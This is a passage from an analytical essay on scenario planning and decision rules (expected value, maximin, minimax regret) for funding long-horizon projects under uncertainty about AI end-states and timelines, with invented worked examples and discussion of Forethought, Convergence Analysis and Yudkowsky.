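Katzke recommends scenario planning for AI largely because forecasting has gone badly. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In his scheme, scenarios complement forecasts by helping people find out which forecasts would change a decision.

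One of his examples comes from the AI developer Anthropic, whose scenarios differ in a single parameter, how difficult it is to make AI safe. Anthropic develops techniques for making AI systems safer and ways to measure how safe they are. If safety is fairly easy, the measurements show that the techniques have worked. If it is close to impossible, the techniques fail, and the measurements help convince other people that the problem is real. A planner who considered only one of these scenarios would miss some of the research's value.

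In a follow-up post, Convergence Analysis reverses the procedure with a "theory of victory", which starts with an acceptable end-state and works back to a strategy for reaching it. The end-state must keep the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible for a very long time and leave humanity free to change its mind, which rules out a safe but permanent tyranny. The strategy must be plausible and specify actions people can take, so "We get lucky and AI hits a wall" doesn't qualify. The theory as a whole should also work across the plausible scenarios, if necessary by prescribing different strategies for different ones.

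A low yearly risk isn't enough, since a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. But even at a thousand years, with the same risk every year, the chance of catastrophe within a century is nearly 10%, which few people would call negligible. Katzke's first post suggested that the yearly risk should keep falling. When a reader objected that a constant risk would be acceptable if it were low enough to make the expected time to failure millions of years, Katzke agreed.

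Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates. The first is an international moratorium on AI beyond some level of capability. The second is an "AI Leviathan", a well-controlled AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The third is defensive acceleration, in which defensive uses of AI stay ahead of offensive ones. Convergence Analysis doesn't choose among them, so a planner has to check a project against all three. Under a moratorium, there might be no AI systems for the AI rights charter to protect. The charter would matter a great deal at the founding of a Leviathan, and it might spread piecemeal under defensive acceleration.

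Readers disputed the candidates on the list and what it left out. One proposed a world where a few powers avoid war because they get along or because each could destroy the others. Another replied that such a balance would encourage a race towards more powerful AI and would turn into something else within a few years. This repeats the disagreement about multipolar worlds, and the reply depends on AI progress being fast enough to make the balance fail.

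Another reader argued that a permanent moratorium would have to cover home computers as well as data centres, because better algorithms would eventually let a laptop run a dangerous model. The same reader thought controlling data centres might be enough for ten or twenty years. If so, a moratorium limited to data centres would work only temporarily, and its supporters would still need an end-state to follow it.

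The history of nuclear weapons, which Convergence Analysis uses as its main precedent, is a problem for the method. After 1945 Einstein argued for a world government because he found the alternatives, preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states, intolerable, but the world of nuclear-armed states is what followed. Mutual deterrence fails the test for an acceptable end-state because it depends on governments behaving rationally, yet it has lasted for decades. The danger remains, as Convergence Analysis would fairly point out, but a planner in 1946 who considered only acceptable end-states would have prepared nothing for the world that followed.

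### What the experiments found

There is little evidence on whether scenario planning improves decisions. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, rarely with robust evidence. Many of the published cases are success stories. In one, from MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, a scenario about a deregulated global market led the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. Such cases show that scenarios can influence a decision, but not what the company would have done otherwise or how often the method fails.

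No experiment has followed decisions for decades to see how they turned out. Phadnis and colleagues explain that even if one did, too many other things affect the outcome to credit or blame the planning. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made more money, but successful companies may have more time for scenario planning. Researchers have therefore mostly measured how people's judgement changes soon after a scenario exercise.

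In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share and to give a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students were less confident and gave wider ranges. This would be an improvement if their first ranges were too narrow, as people's ranges often are. But the experiment had no control group, and wider ranges aren't always more accurate.

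Schoemaker thinks scenarios work partly through the conjunction fallacy: people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of the events in it, which is impossible. A vivid story makes a neglected future feel likelier, and this counteracts the planner's overconfidence in the expected one. If he is right, how likely a good scenario feels is a poor basis for assigning it a probability afterwards. Philip Tetlock's scenario experiments also raise this problem.

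Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population fifty years ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. The undergraduates may have known less about these subjects than the MBA students knew about the business questions they had chosen themselves, but nobody has established that this explains the difference.

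Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. Scenario planning reduced the bias, and it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just done a careful exercise may well feel that they decided carefully.

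The transport workshops are the experiments closest to real long-horizon planning. Participants included company owners, executives and government planners, and the agencies planned to use their advice on investments for the next thirty years. Each participant answered the same questions before seeing any scenario, after working through one, and after hearing about all of them.

Seeing several scenarios in workshops changed many opinions but barely changed overall confidence. At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of 343 judgements, revising either the recommendation or how sure they were of it, but they called 46% of the judgements highly certain both before and after. At an ocean port, nearly 70% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. The workshops had no control group, so some of these changes may have happened only because people answered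 the same question twice.

Working through a single scenario pushed people towards the projects that suited it. In the port study, when experts changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the groups decided by vote which investments counted as useful, so some of the effect could come from people agreeing with their colleagues. Either way, a funder who has spent a day working through one vivid AI scenario should expect to favour the projects that fit it, whether or not the scenario is likely.

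In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure. After the experts had seen several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65% of the recommendations to 50%, and support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The result is less certain than its very small p-value suggests, because the statistical test treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as if each came from a different person. Support for the least flexible option may have stayed as high as 50% because the experts thought American roads and bridges needed repair whatever happened.

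Flexibility isn't always worth having, of course. A charter team that keeps every option open for twenty years may never write a charter.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is good evidence that the way planners present uncertainty affects what people choose. Whether the scenario group chose better depends on how much weight the worst futures deserved, and judging that requires probabilities.

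Only one of these experiments comes close to measuring success. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business game in which they had to abandon their old strategy to do well. Players who imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. But the game was designed to reward switching. If the old strategy had still been best, the same exercise might have led some players to abandon it.

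Whoever runs a workshop can also influence the scenarios it produces. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies in which researchers showed managers, executives and postgraduates real but one-sided views of the business environment before they built their scenarios. Seeing these views could dramatically change the futures participants described. A group that imagines AI end-states the week after an alarming incident will probably write different scenarios from one that meets during a quiet month.

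Scenario planning also seems to have the least effect on the people who are most confident in their views. In the transport workshops, about 36% of the judgements that experts had been most certain about changed after they worked through a scenario, compared with roughly 70% of their other judgements at the state department. Healey and Hodgkinson found a weaker effect among players who had done very well with the old strategy. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, which compares a successful exercise with a failed one, suggests interviewing participants beforehand to find out whether the organisation is receptive. Some of this resistance may be reasonable, since an expert can be certain because the evidence is good. But a funder who is already convinced that a singleton is coming probably won't change their mind after an afternoon spent on four scenarios.

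## How is a long-horizon project scored against the scenarios?

The experts in the transport workshops scored investments inside one scenario at a time. A funder who can pay for only one project also has to combine the scores, usually as a weighted sum. The planner lists scenarios that exclude one another and together cover every possibility, gives each scenario s a probability P(s), and estimates V(a,s), the value that project a would add if s came about. The project's expected value is

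EV(a) = Σ P(s) × V(a,s)

Here Σ means adding up over all the scenarios.

The scenarios need a date, because a world that is multipolar in 2060 could be a singleton by 2100. Their probabilities have to add up to 1. V(a,s) is *added* value, the difference between how well scenario s goes with project a and without it, so a project scores zero in a very good world that would have been just as good without it. The projects should cost about the same. If they don't, the planner can compare value per pound spent.

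### A worked example

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects and wants to know how each would fare fifty years from now. The numbers in this example are invented. One point is the good that an ordinary, well-run grant of the same size would do.

Project A is an institute that studies how rival AI-run powers could bargain. Project B is research on a charter for a single governing system. Project C is a reserve of seeds and knowledge. "No transformation" means that AI has not changed how the world is governed.

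| | Singleton (0.3) | Multipolar (0.5) | No transformation (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: bargaining institute** | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.4 |
| **B: charter** | 14 | 1 | 0 | 4.7 |
| **C: reserve** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 |

The institute is worthless under a singleton, because a singleton has no rivals to bargain with. It is slightly useful in an untransformed world, where ordinary states might borrow its ideas. The charter could matter enormously when a singleton is founded, but hardly at all otherwise. The reserve is somewhat useful in every scenario, and most useful where no advanced AI could help people recover what they had lost.

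The sums are:

- A: 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4
- B: 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.7
- C: 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.9

A wins, though its lead over C is small enough for a modest change in the probabilities to reverse it.

A funder can drop a project without using probabilities if another project does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, says decision theorists agree on this, and that the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. This rule eliminates none of the three projects here.

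### Three rules of choice

Gains and losses average out over many bets when the bets are independent, as they are for an insurer with thousands of unrelated customers. This common defense of expected value is weaker for a foundation whose grants all depend on which end-state arrives. If a singleton arrives, all the grants aimed at a multipolar world fail together.

A better defence appeals to consistency. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, summarise results going back to the statistician Leonard Savage, which show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable-looking conditions must act as if they had assigned probabilities to the scenarios and were maximising expected utility. Utility can count large gains at less than face value, so the argument allows for risk aversion. But a funder who cares only about the total good done, and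 trusts the probabilities at least roughly, should pick A.

Under maximin, the funder chooses the project whose worst result is best. The worst results are 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, so the funder picks C. The rule suits someone who has to guarantee a minimum, such as the trustee of a community's only seed bank. It needs no probabilities, but it treats an unlikely scenario the same as a likely one.

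Maximin works badly when one scenario is terrible whatever anyone does. Anderson and Zachary point out that a tiny difference between projects in such a scenario can decide which one is chosen. If there is no difference, maximin can't choose between them. For example, if the table also included a scenario in which AI kills everyone and every project is worth 0, all three projects would tie. The funder could break the tie by comparing the next-worst results, which would select C again, but maximin doesn't include that step.

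Minimax regret avoids this problem. A project's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best project for that scenario. The funder finds each project's largest regret and chooses the project for which it is smallest. The best available values are 14 in a singleton, 10 in a multipolar world and 6 with no transformation, which gives these regrets:

| | Singleton | Multipolar | No transformation | Largest regret |
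|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: bargaining institute** | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| **B: charter** | 0 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| **C: reserve** | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The funder picks B. So three reasonable rules lead to three different choices from the same table, even though the funder's beliefs about the future are the same under each rule.

Minimax regret appeals particularly to public bodies. Anderson and Zachary explain that it gives officials a clear procedure, which helps them avoid suspicions of favouritism when a decision is worth a lot of money to some firms, and that it lets them avoid arguing over probabilities. Manski and two colleagues applied it to climate policy, where several dozen modelling groups have been unable to establish which model is best.

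*The Scenario Culture* (2019), a critique of how planners use scenarios, objects that sparing decision-makers discomfort is a poor basis for a decision, and so is a seemingly deliberate attempt to avoid probabilities. The objection about discomfort seems unfair to Manski's version, in which regret is a measured shortfall rather than a feeling. Averaging regret is also harmless, because it always gives the same ranking as expected value. Here the funder's expected regrets are 5.0 for A, 5.7 for B and 5.5 for C. Minimax regret can disagree with expected value only because it ignores everything except the largest shortfall.

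Because of that feature, adding a project that nobody would fund can change which project the funder chooses. Suppose someone proposes Project D, a private force of arms inspectors. It is worth 12 in a multipolar world and 0 with no transformation, but −10 under a singleton, which would treat it as a rebellion. D has the lowest expected value (3), the lowest worst-case value and the largest regret (24), so nobody would fund it. But D raises the best available value in a multipolar world to 12, which raises B's largest regret to 11. C's largest regret stays at 10, so the funder switches from B to C. C's supporters would therefore have a good reason to propose D, and Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract could exploit this effect.

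### How a few scenarios can settle the choice

If the funder deleted the "no transformation" scenario from the table, they would still choose B under minimax regret, because no project has its largest regret in that scenario. Deleting the singleton scenario would change the choice to A.

Britain has used minimax regret, there called "least worst regret", to decide how much electricity-generating capacity to pay for several years ahead. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) reworked the calculation for the winter of 2019–20. The grid operator had considered 19 scenarios and variants, but two of them, one with low demand and one with cold weather, determined the result of 47.8 gigawatts. The other 17 made no difference as long as none became more extreme than those two. Both were minor variants, which planners might easily have defined with less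 care than the main scenarios.

In that case, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Giving the scenarios equal probabilities produced answers between 47.7 and 48.1 gigawatts, depending on which scenarios Zachary included. He attributes this partly to the scenarios being spaced fairly evenly between the extremes. Planners can also adjust generating capacity in small steps. There is no middle value between a bargaining institute and a charter, so changing the rule can change which project is chosen.

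The operator still uses the least-worst-regret rule but no longer accepts its result without adjustment. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the operator's recommended 5.0 gigawatts for one auction included 0.4 gigawatts on top of the rule's result. The analysis now has fewer scenarios and variants, and the operator added the extra capacity to stay as cautious as in previous years. The panel supported the addition but asked for a more formal way of setting it. The officials evidently had a view about how much risk was acceptable, and the rule no longer matched that view when applied to the new set of scenarios.

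### Specialising and spreading

The table should contain each grant's marginal value, which is the value it adds given what other people already fund. If another foundation is paying for a bargaining institute, a second one will probably add less than the first did.

Suppose each further grant to the same project adds half as much as the one before. A second grant to A then has an expected value of 2.7 points, well below a first grant to B or C. A community with three grants to make gets 15.0 points by funding each project once, and about 9.5 by giving all three grants to A. It should therefore spread its money, even if every member uses the same probabilities and cares only about expected value. But if A could absorb all three grants without diminishing returns, giving them all to A would be better, because it would yield 16.2 points.

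A small donor is in a different position, because a project that is the best use of a risk-neutral donor's first dollar may well be the best use of the rest, as the EA Forum's entry on *philanthropic diversification* explains. JKM (2022), in *Against philanthropic diversification*, likewise advises donors who want to do the most good not to spread their risk. This reasoning fails when the gift is very large or the recipient very small, because the money then brings diminishing returns. It also fails, as *philanthropic diversification* notes, when many donors choose the same project at once. For example, three funders who use the same table without coordinating will each fund A.

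*The value of coordination* (2016), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the habit behind this mistake the "single player approach". A person compares what happens if they act with what happens if they don't, and assumes everyone else will behave the same either way. 80,000 Hours thinks this worked pretty well when effective altruism was small but starts to fail in a community of thousands. Its later guide, *Doing good together*, recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people are more willing to specialise, do more to gain information, and spread out.

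Individuals can specialise while a community spreads its budget across projects, because a career often has increasing returns and a community's budget has diminishing ones. Suppose a researcher who spends half a career on a project achieves only a quarter of what a full career would, because the best work comes late. If the expected values in the table are what a full career would add, splitting the career between A and C yields about 2.6 points, compared with 5.4 for staying with A. This is the reasoning behind Dickens's advice that individuals often do better to specialise. It holds where skills take a long time to build and one person's work is too small to exhaust the opportunities in a field. It is much weaker for a manager whose skills transfer easily between projects.

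Other people's choices can still change *which* speciality someone should choose. If a hundred people work on A and nobody works on B, the next person may well do more good on B, even though A has the higher expected value in the table. A community can only divide its work well if its members know roughly who is working on what.

Another argument for spreading funding across projects starts from doubts about the table itself. The EA Forum post *diversification is underrated* observes that a formal problem usually has one best solution, but setting up the problem requires many assumptions. It recommends a portfolio that does well, or nearly so, under a variety of plausible assumptions. If the funder can put a probability on each set of assumptions, they should average over those too, and one project will usually come out ahead again. A funder who can't do that has a reason to spread even without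 diminishing returns.

Minimax regret can turn that reason into a specific split. Manski describes a planner choosing between two medical treatments without knowing which is better. If the planner can give some patients one treatment and some the other, a mixture minimizes the largest regret, because any error then affects only part of the population. The same holds in the running example if half a grant produces half the value. Putting about 61% of the money into B and 39% into A, with nothing for the safe-looking project C, reduces the largest regret from 9 to about 5.5. The mixture has an expected value of about 5.0, which is 0.4 points less than funding A alone. But the calculation fails if half a grant produces less than half the value, as it may for an institute that can't operate on half its funding.

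### Where do the values come from?

The scoring so far treats the nine values in the table as given. Estimating what a charter would be worth under a singleton is at least as hard as estimating the probabilities, which usually get most of the attention, because nobody has ever seen a singleton.

Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, are fairly optimistic about this step. They accept that long-term strategic problems often involve too many interacting causes to model as a whole. But they argue that once a planner fixes a scenario, the situation within it becomes more familiar, and people know enough to build useful models of what each strategy would achieve. The planner can then score each strategy on several criteria within each scenario.

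This seems reasonable for agricultural policy, their own worked example, because economists have already seen droughts and high grain prices like those a scenario might specify. Assuming a singleton doesn't help in the same way, because it leaves open who or what governs and whether they would read a charter written decades earlier. There is little evidence even for ordinary strategy. *Exploring the impact of evaluating strategic options in a scenario-based multi-criteria framework* (Ram and Montibeller, 2013) describes the systematic assessment of options after the scenarios are ready as one of the least explored aspects of scenario planning.

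People who accept the same scenarios can therefore fill in very different values. Dickens scores most work for animals at zero if ASI is near and alignment is off track. Faville replied in a comment on the post that decision theory research might still help find ways to make even an unaligned ASI's behaviour better for sentient beings. He also thought foundational research might be useful on short timelines, because automated researchers could do a lot of thinking in a few calendar years. Neither can cite observations of such a world, but replacing a zero with even a small number could change which project ranks first.

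A small change in one guess behind a score can change which project the funder chooses. Suppose the funder gave the charter 14 in a singleton by guessing that the singleton's founders have a 7% chance of using it, and that it would be worth 200 points if they did. At 8.5%, the charter is worth 17 in a singleton, its expected value rises to 5.6, and it overtakes A. At 6%, it is worth 12, and a funder who follows minimax regret switches from B to C. Only the maximin choice stays the same, because the charter is worth nothing if there is no transformation, whatever a singleton's founders would do with it. The funder has no record of past singletons to help decide between 6% and 8.5%.

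## When does it make sense to plan for only one scenario?

A planner can sometimes leave out a scenario without changing the choice. Suppose the funder in the running example adds a fourth scenario, with a 50% chance, in which AI kills everyone and every project is worth nothing. If the other three scenarios keep their relative odds, every expected value halves. The bargaining institute falls from 5.4 to 2.7, the reserve from 4.9 to 2.45 and the charter from 4.7 to 2.35, so the institute still ranks first. The funder can therefore plan as though the catastrophe were impossible, without knowing its probability, provided that none of the projects could help prevent it.

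Planning for a single scenario takes the same reasoning further. The difference in expected value between projects a and b is

EV(a) − EV(b) = Σ P(s) × [V(a,s) − V(b,s)]

If two projects do equally well in every scenario but one, the difference in their expected value is the probability of that scenario multiplied by the difference between the projects there. A lower probability makes the difference in expected value smaller but doesn't change which project has the higher one. The planner should therefore choose whichever project does better in that scenario, even if the scenario has only a 1% chance of happening.

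Planning for only one scenario makes sense only if all the projects being compared, including spending the money on something else, would do equally well in the other scenarios. It isn't enough for those scenarios to be unlikely or hopeless in general. If the chosen scenario has only a 1% chance, that matters a great deal when an alternative pays off in the other 99%.

### Probability times leverage

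Few real choices meet that condition exactly, so the planner has to ask how much each scenario contributes. Leverage is how much an effort changes the outcome if a particular scenario holds. In the running example, leverage is the score in the table, which is 14 for the charter under a singleton and 10 for the institute in a multipolar world.

Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 for the charter and 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 for the institute. The reserve's largest contribution is 2.5, in the multipolar world. A funder who judged each project by its largest contribution alone would rank them institute, charter, reserve. Adding up the contributions from every scenario puts the reserve second, because it does some good in all of them. The shortcut still identifies the best project here, but if another foundation had already paid for the institute, a funder using it would choose the charter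 over the reserve, which is the better project.

Planning for one scenario becomes a bet when the planner ignores the probabilities. A funder who goes wherever leverage is highest funds the charter and gives up 0.7 points of expected value. A funder who treats the most likely scenario as certain can do worse. If the private force of arms inspectors is on the list, this funder chooses it because it beats the institute in a multipolar world, even though it is worth −10 under a singleton and has the lowest expected value of the four options. Planning for one scenario is reasonable if the choice makes little difference in the others, but not if the plan does serious harm in them and the planner has stopped checking for it.

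### Do short timelines give more leverage?

People have worked out this argument most fully for AI timelines, where the scenarios are arrival dates. Many people prepare for AI to arrive soon because they think their work would matter more if it did, even though they don't claim that it probably will.

One reason to plan only for short timelines is that they are neglected. If AI transforms the world in two years, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them counts for more. Short timelines are also more predictable, since the companies, governments and technology involved would be much like today's. *Timelines to what?* uses both points to argue against research aimed at longer timelines, which others will have time to do and which has to speculate about conditions that may be quite different from the present. It objects less to a master's degree, which also gives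 up the neglected early years but is fairly useful whatever the world looks like afterwards.

Advocates of planning for short timelines add that short timelines are riskier, and that riskier worlds offer more to gain. Whether they do depends on how risky they are. Suppose a project can double the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving). A 50% chance of survival rises to about 67%, but a 95% chance rises only to 97.4%, and a 1% chance only to about 2%. If survival is 50% likely on short timelines and 95% likely on long ones, the project therefore helps far more on short timelines. If the figures are 1% and 50%, it helps far more on long ones, even though short timelines are still more dangerous.

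Leverage also depends on who is acting. An employee of a leading AI company can do far more in a year than a school pupil can, so the two can reasonably prepare for different dates even if they agree on the probabilities. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating an international agreement, has to be done in sequence and can't be finished in eighteen months, however much money is spent on it.

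The probabilities are usually spread out too. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting powerful AI soon, made a very broad forecast in early 2026. It implied a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

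Someone who accepts a broad forecast might still focus on one scenario. They could give a 25% chance to full automation of AI research within two and a half years and still advise most people to concentrate on that possibility, because work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if timelines turn out longer. With equal leverage, such work must keep more than two-thirds of its value in the other 75% of cases to beat work that is useful only in those cases. Training safety researchers may meet that threshold, but a plan built around the current heads of a few companies is less likely to.

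Supporters of a short-timelines focus generally expect it to do little harm if AI comes later. Critics disagree, pointing to developers who argue that AI is coming anyway, so responsible people should be at the forefront, and who then push the forefront forward. If the critics are right, that plan resembles the arms inspectors in the running example, and the harm it does in other scenarios should count when deciding whether to adopt it.

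### Forethought's estimates

The usual argument leaves out how good the future would be if an AI takeover were prevented. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher calls rough, argues that this future may be better on some timelines than on others, so the value of preventing a takeover may vary too.

Let p be the chance of avoiding takeover and v the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The expected value of the future is p × v. Raising p by a small amount Δp adds Δp × v, which Forethought calls takeover impact. Raising v by Δv adds p × Δv, which Forethought calls trajectory impact. A planner who measures a project's leverage only by how much risk it removes counts Δp and ignores v.

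Mia and Will estimated v for worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the rows above it. Each cell gives Mia's figure first.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
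| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or of bargaining between values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| **Published value of the future** | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

"Extreme concentration" means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. For that row, Mia gave China a 10% chance of gaining decisive superiority if the date is 2027, 30% if it is 2035 and 50% if it is 2045, and thought extreme concentration about 50% likely if China did gain it. But she thought the risk of a coup in a dominant United States would fall from 22% to 10% and then 7% across those dates, because slower progress would give institutions more time to prepare. The two trends roughly offset each other, and the overall risk is slightly lower for 2035 than for the other two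 dates.

The future is worth 29% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one by Mia's figures, and 54% more by Will's. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is. If a planner thought 2035 twice as likely as 2027, the equivalent cut in the 2027 world would double, to between about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

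Forethought advises people who already understand the problem and can start at once to concentrate on short timelines, because it thinks they may well meet the lower threshold. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully before 2028, when trained people would be scarcer than money. Resources would also grow two- to sixfold over eight more years at the 10–25% annual rate that Forethought cites for the effective altruism community. But governments and other donors would have become more active by then, leaving less risk to remove.

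For anyone trying to raise v, Forethought tentatively favors planning for timelines as long as 2045. It expects takeover to be less likely then, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. It isn't sure whether improvements would be easier to make. People would know more, but today's safety researchers might have lost their close ties to the leading AI projects, especially if governments ran them or China had taken the lead.

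The estimates deserve little weight. Mia called her figures in three of the four rows illegible guesses, and Will was particularly unsure of his in one row. Both said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. Both had initially expected longer timelines to look better. Their values for 2035 differ by a factor of four, mainly because Will thought good enough values were much less likely to prevail than Mia did. They agree that 2035 is best, but they used the same model and many of the same considerations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mia also seems to have made an arithmetic error, since her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change her ranking.

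The point that still holds is that the comparison should include v, the value of the future saved. A project that looks twice as good at preventing takeover in one world is no better overall if the future it saves there is worth half as much.

### From dates to end-states

That reminder applies unchanged to end-states. A singleton's charter of AI rights is worth less if the singleton is likely to ruin the future in some other way. Multiplying probability by leverage also works for end-states, since the formula is the same whether scenarios are defined by date or by form of government.

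Neglectedness is a weaker reason to plan for one end-state than to plan for a short timeline. If most funders are preparing for a world of rival powers, work on a singleton may be neglected, and an extra grant there may go further. But a short timeline keeps people out of the field because nobody can train a researcher in a few months, while a singleton that forms in 2070 leaves plenty of time for others to join. Predictability also gives little reason to plan for one end-state. AI that arrives next year will arrive in a familiar world, but nobody has lived under a singleton or in a world of AI-run powers.

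The argument from flexibility is the hardest to apply to other cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 30% chance of arriving within five years. Work aimed at an early arrival is worth 10 only if AI arrives by then, and work aimed at a later arrival is worth 10 only if it doesn't. Starting the long-timelines work now has an expected value of 7. Doing the short-timelines work first and switching after five years has an expected value of 3 from the early case, plus up to 7 from the late one, minus any value lost to the delay. Doing the short-timelines work first is therefore better as long as the delay destroys less than 43% of the later work's value. This is a good reason to start with short timelines even if they are unlikely.

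It works because if AI hasn't transformed the world by 2031, the planner will know. But there is no date by which the planner can be sure that the world won't become a singleton. By the time one is visibly forming, its founders may already have made the decisions that the charter was meant to influence. A funder who starts with one end-state and hopes to switch may find out too late that a switch is needed, or may never find out.

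### Comfortable assumptions

The formal argument for planning around one scenario also assumes that people can use it honestly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who considers humanity very unlikely to survive advanced AI, thinks they usually can't. This kind of pessimism encourages people to reason that if their scheme doesn't work, everyone will die anyway, so they should act as if it will work. Yudkowsky attacked this reasoning in 2022.

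If we are doomed in every scenario but one, no project is worth anything in the others, and planning only for that one is harmless on paper. Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that people then repeat the move. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true and assume it away too. Each step seems as reasonable as the first, and nobody keeps count of the assumptions. He thinks that if expected value ever justified staking everything on one improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

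The chance that all such assumptions hold falls quickly as their number grows. If each of four assumptions has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. With ten, it is about 0.1%.

In the running example, this would change the choice. The charter was worth 200 points if a singleton's founders used it. Suppose that requires four things: the founders look for outside advice, they come across this charter, they can carry it out, and their successors keep it. At 50% each, the charter scores 12.5 under a singleton and has an expected value of 4.25, below the institute's 5.4. A funder who takes just one of the four for granted, even with the right probability for a singleton, doubles the score to 25 and gets an expected value of 8.0, which puts the charter first. Taking all four for granted raises the expected value to 60.5.

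Yudkowsky also thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpectedly goes right and people are in a position to use it, having kept their resources and an accurate picture of their situation. Someone who has staked everything on a particular lucky break will probably miss a different one. Desperate schemes also use up money and talent, and many do harm because their inventors answer every criticism by saying that otherwise we are all dead.

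Yudkowsky recommended aiming to "die with dignity", by which he meant raising humanity's odds of survival as much as possible, even if only slightly, without pretending that success is likely. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Ladish accepts the strategy but finds the slogan demoralising. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, an "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind stops trying to limit the damage and plays for one of those draws, knowing that it probably won't come.

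That sounds a lot like the habit Yudkowsky objects to, and Ladish acknowledges the risk. He responds by distinguishing comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work. Any plan that saves humanity will probably need several difficult things to go right, so it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look doubtful.

The distinction is sound, as long as the calculation treats the other conditions as uncertain. If a plan needs four things and each has a 50% chance, raising one of them to 60% raises the chance of overall success from 6.25% to 7.5%, a gain of 1.25 percentage points. Someone who implicitly assumes the other three will see a gain of 10 points, eight times the true figure. On an ordinary day, this person might do the same work as someone who calculated correctly, but the two would decide differently if offered another plan worth a gain of 3 points, or if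 the work began to have serious side effects.

Commenters on Ladish's post objected that, unlike a card player who knows which cards are in the deck, people don't know all their outs and may wreck several while pursuing the one they noticed. One added that if an out is just the next few turns going less badly than expected, playing soundly in general is better than gambling on a particular card. Another pictured a hundred people each playing to their own outs and getting in one another's way. Ladish was more worried that people would stop looking for good plans at all, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

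They disagree mainly about which mistake is more common, and nobody in the exchange had data on that. But for a long-horizon project, Yudkowsky's worry seems more pressing. A card player finds out within minutes whether a gamble worked, while someone who spends thirty years preparing for one end-state can accumulate many assumptions and get very little feedback to correct them.

### Are long projects pointless if AI comes soon?

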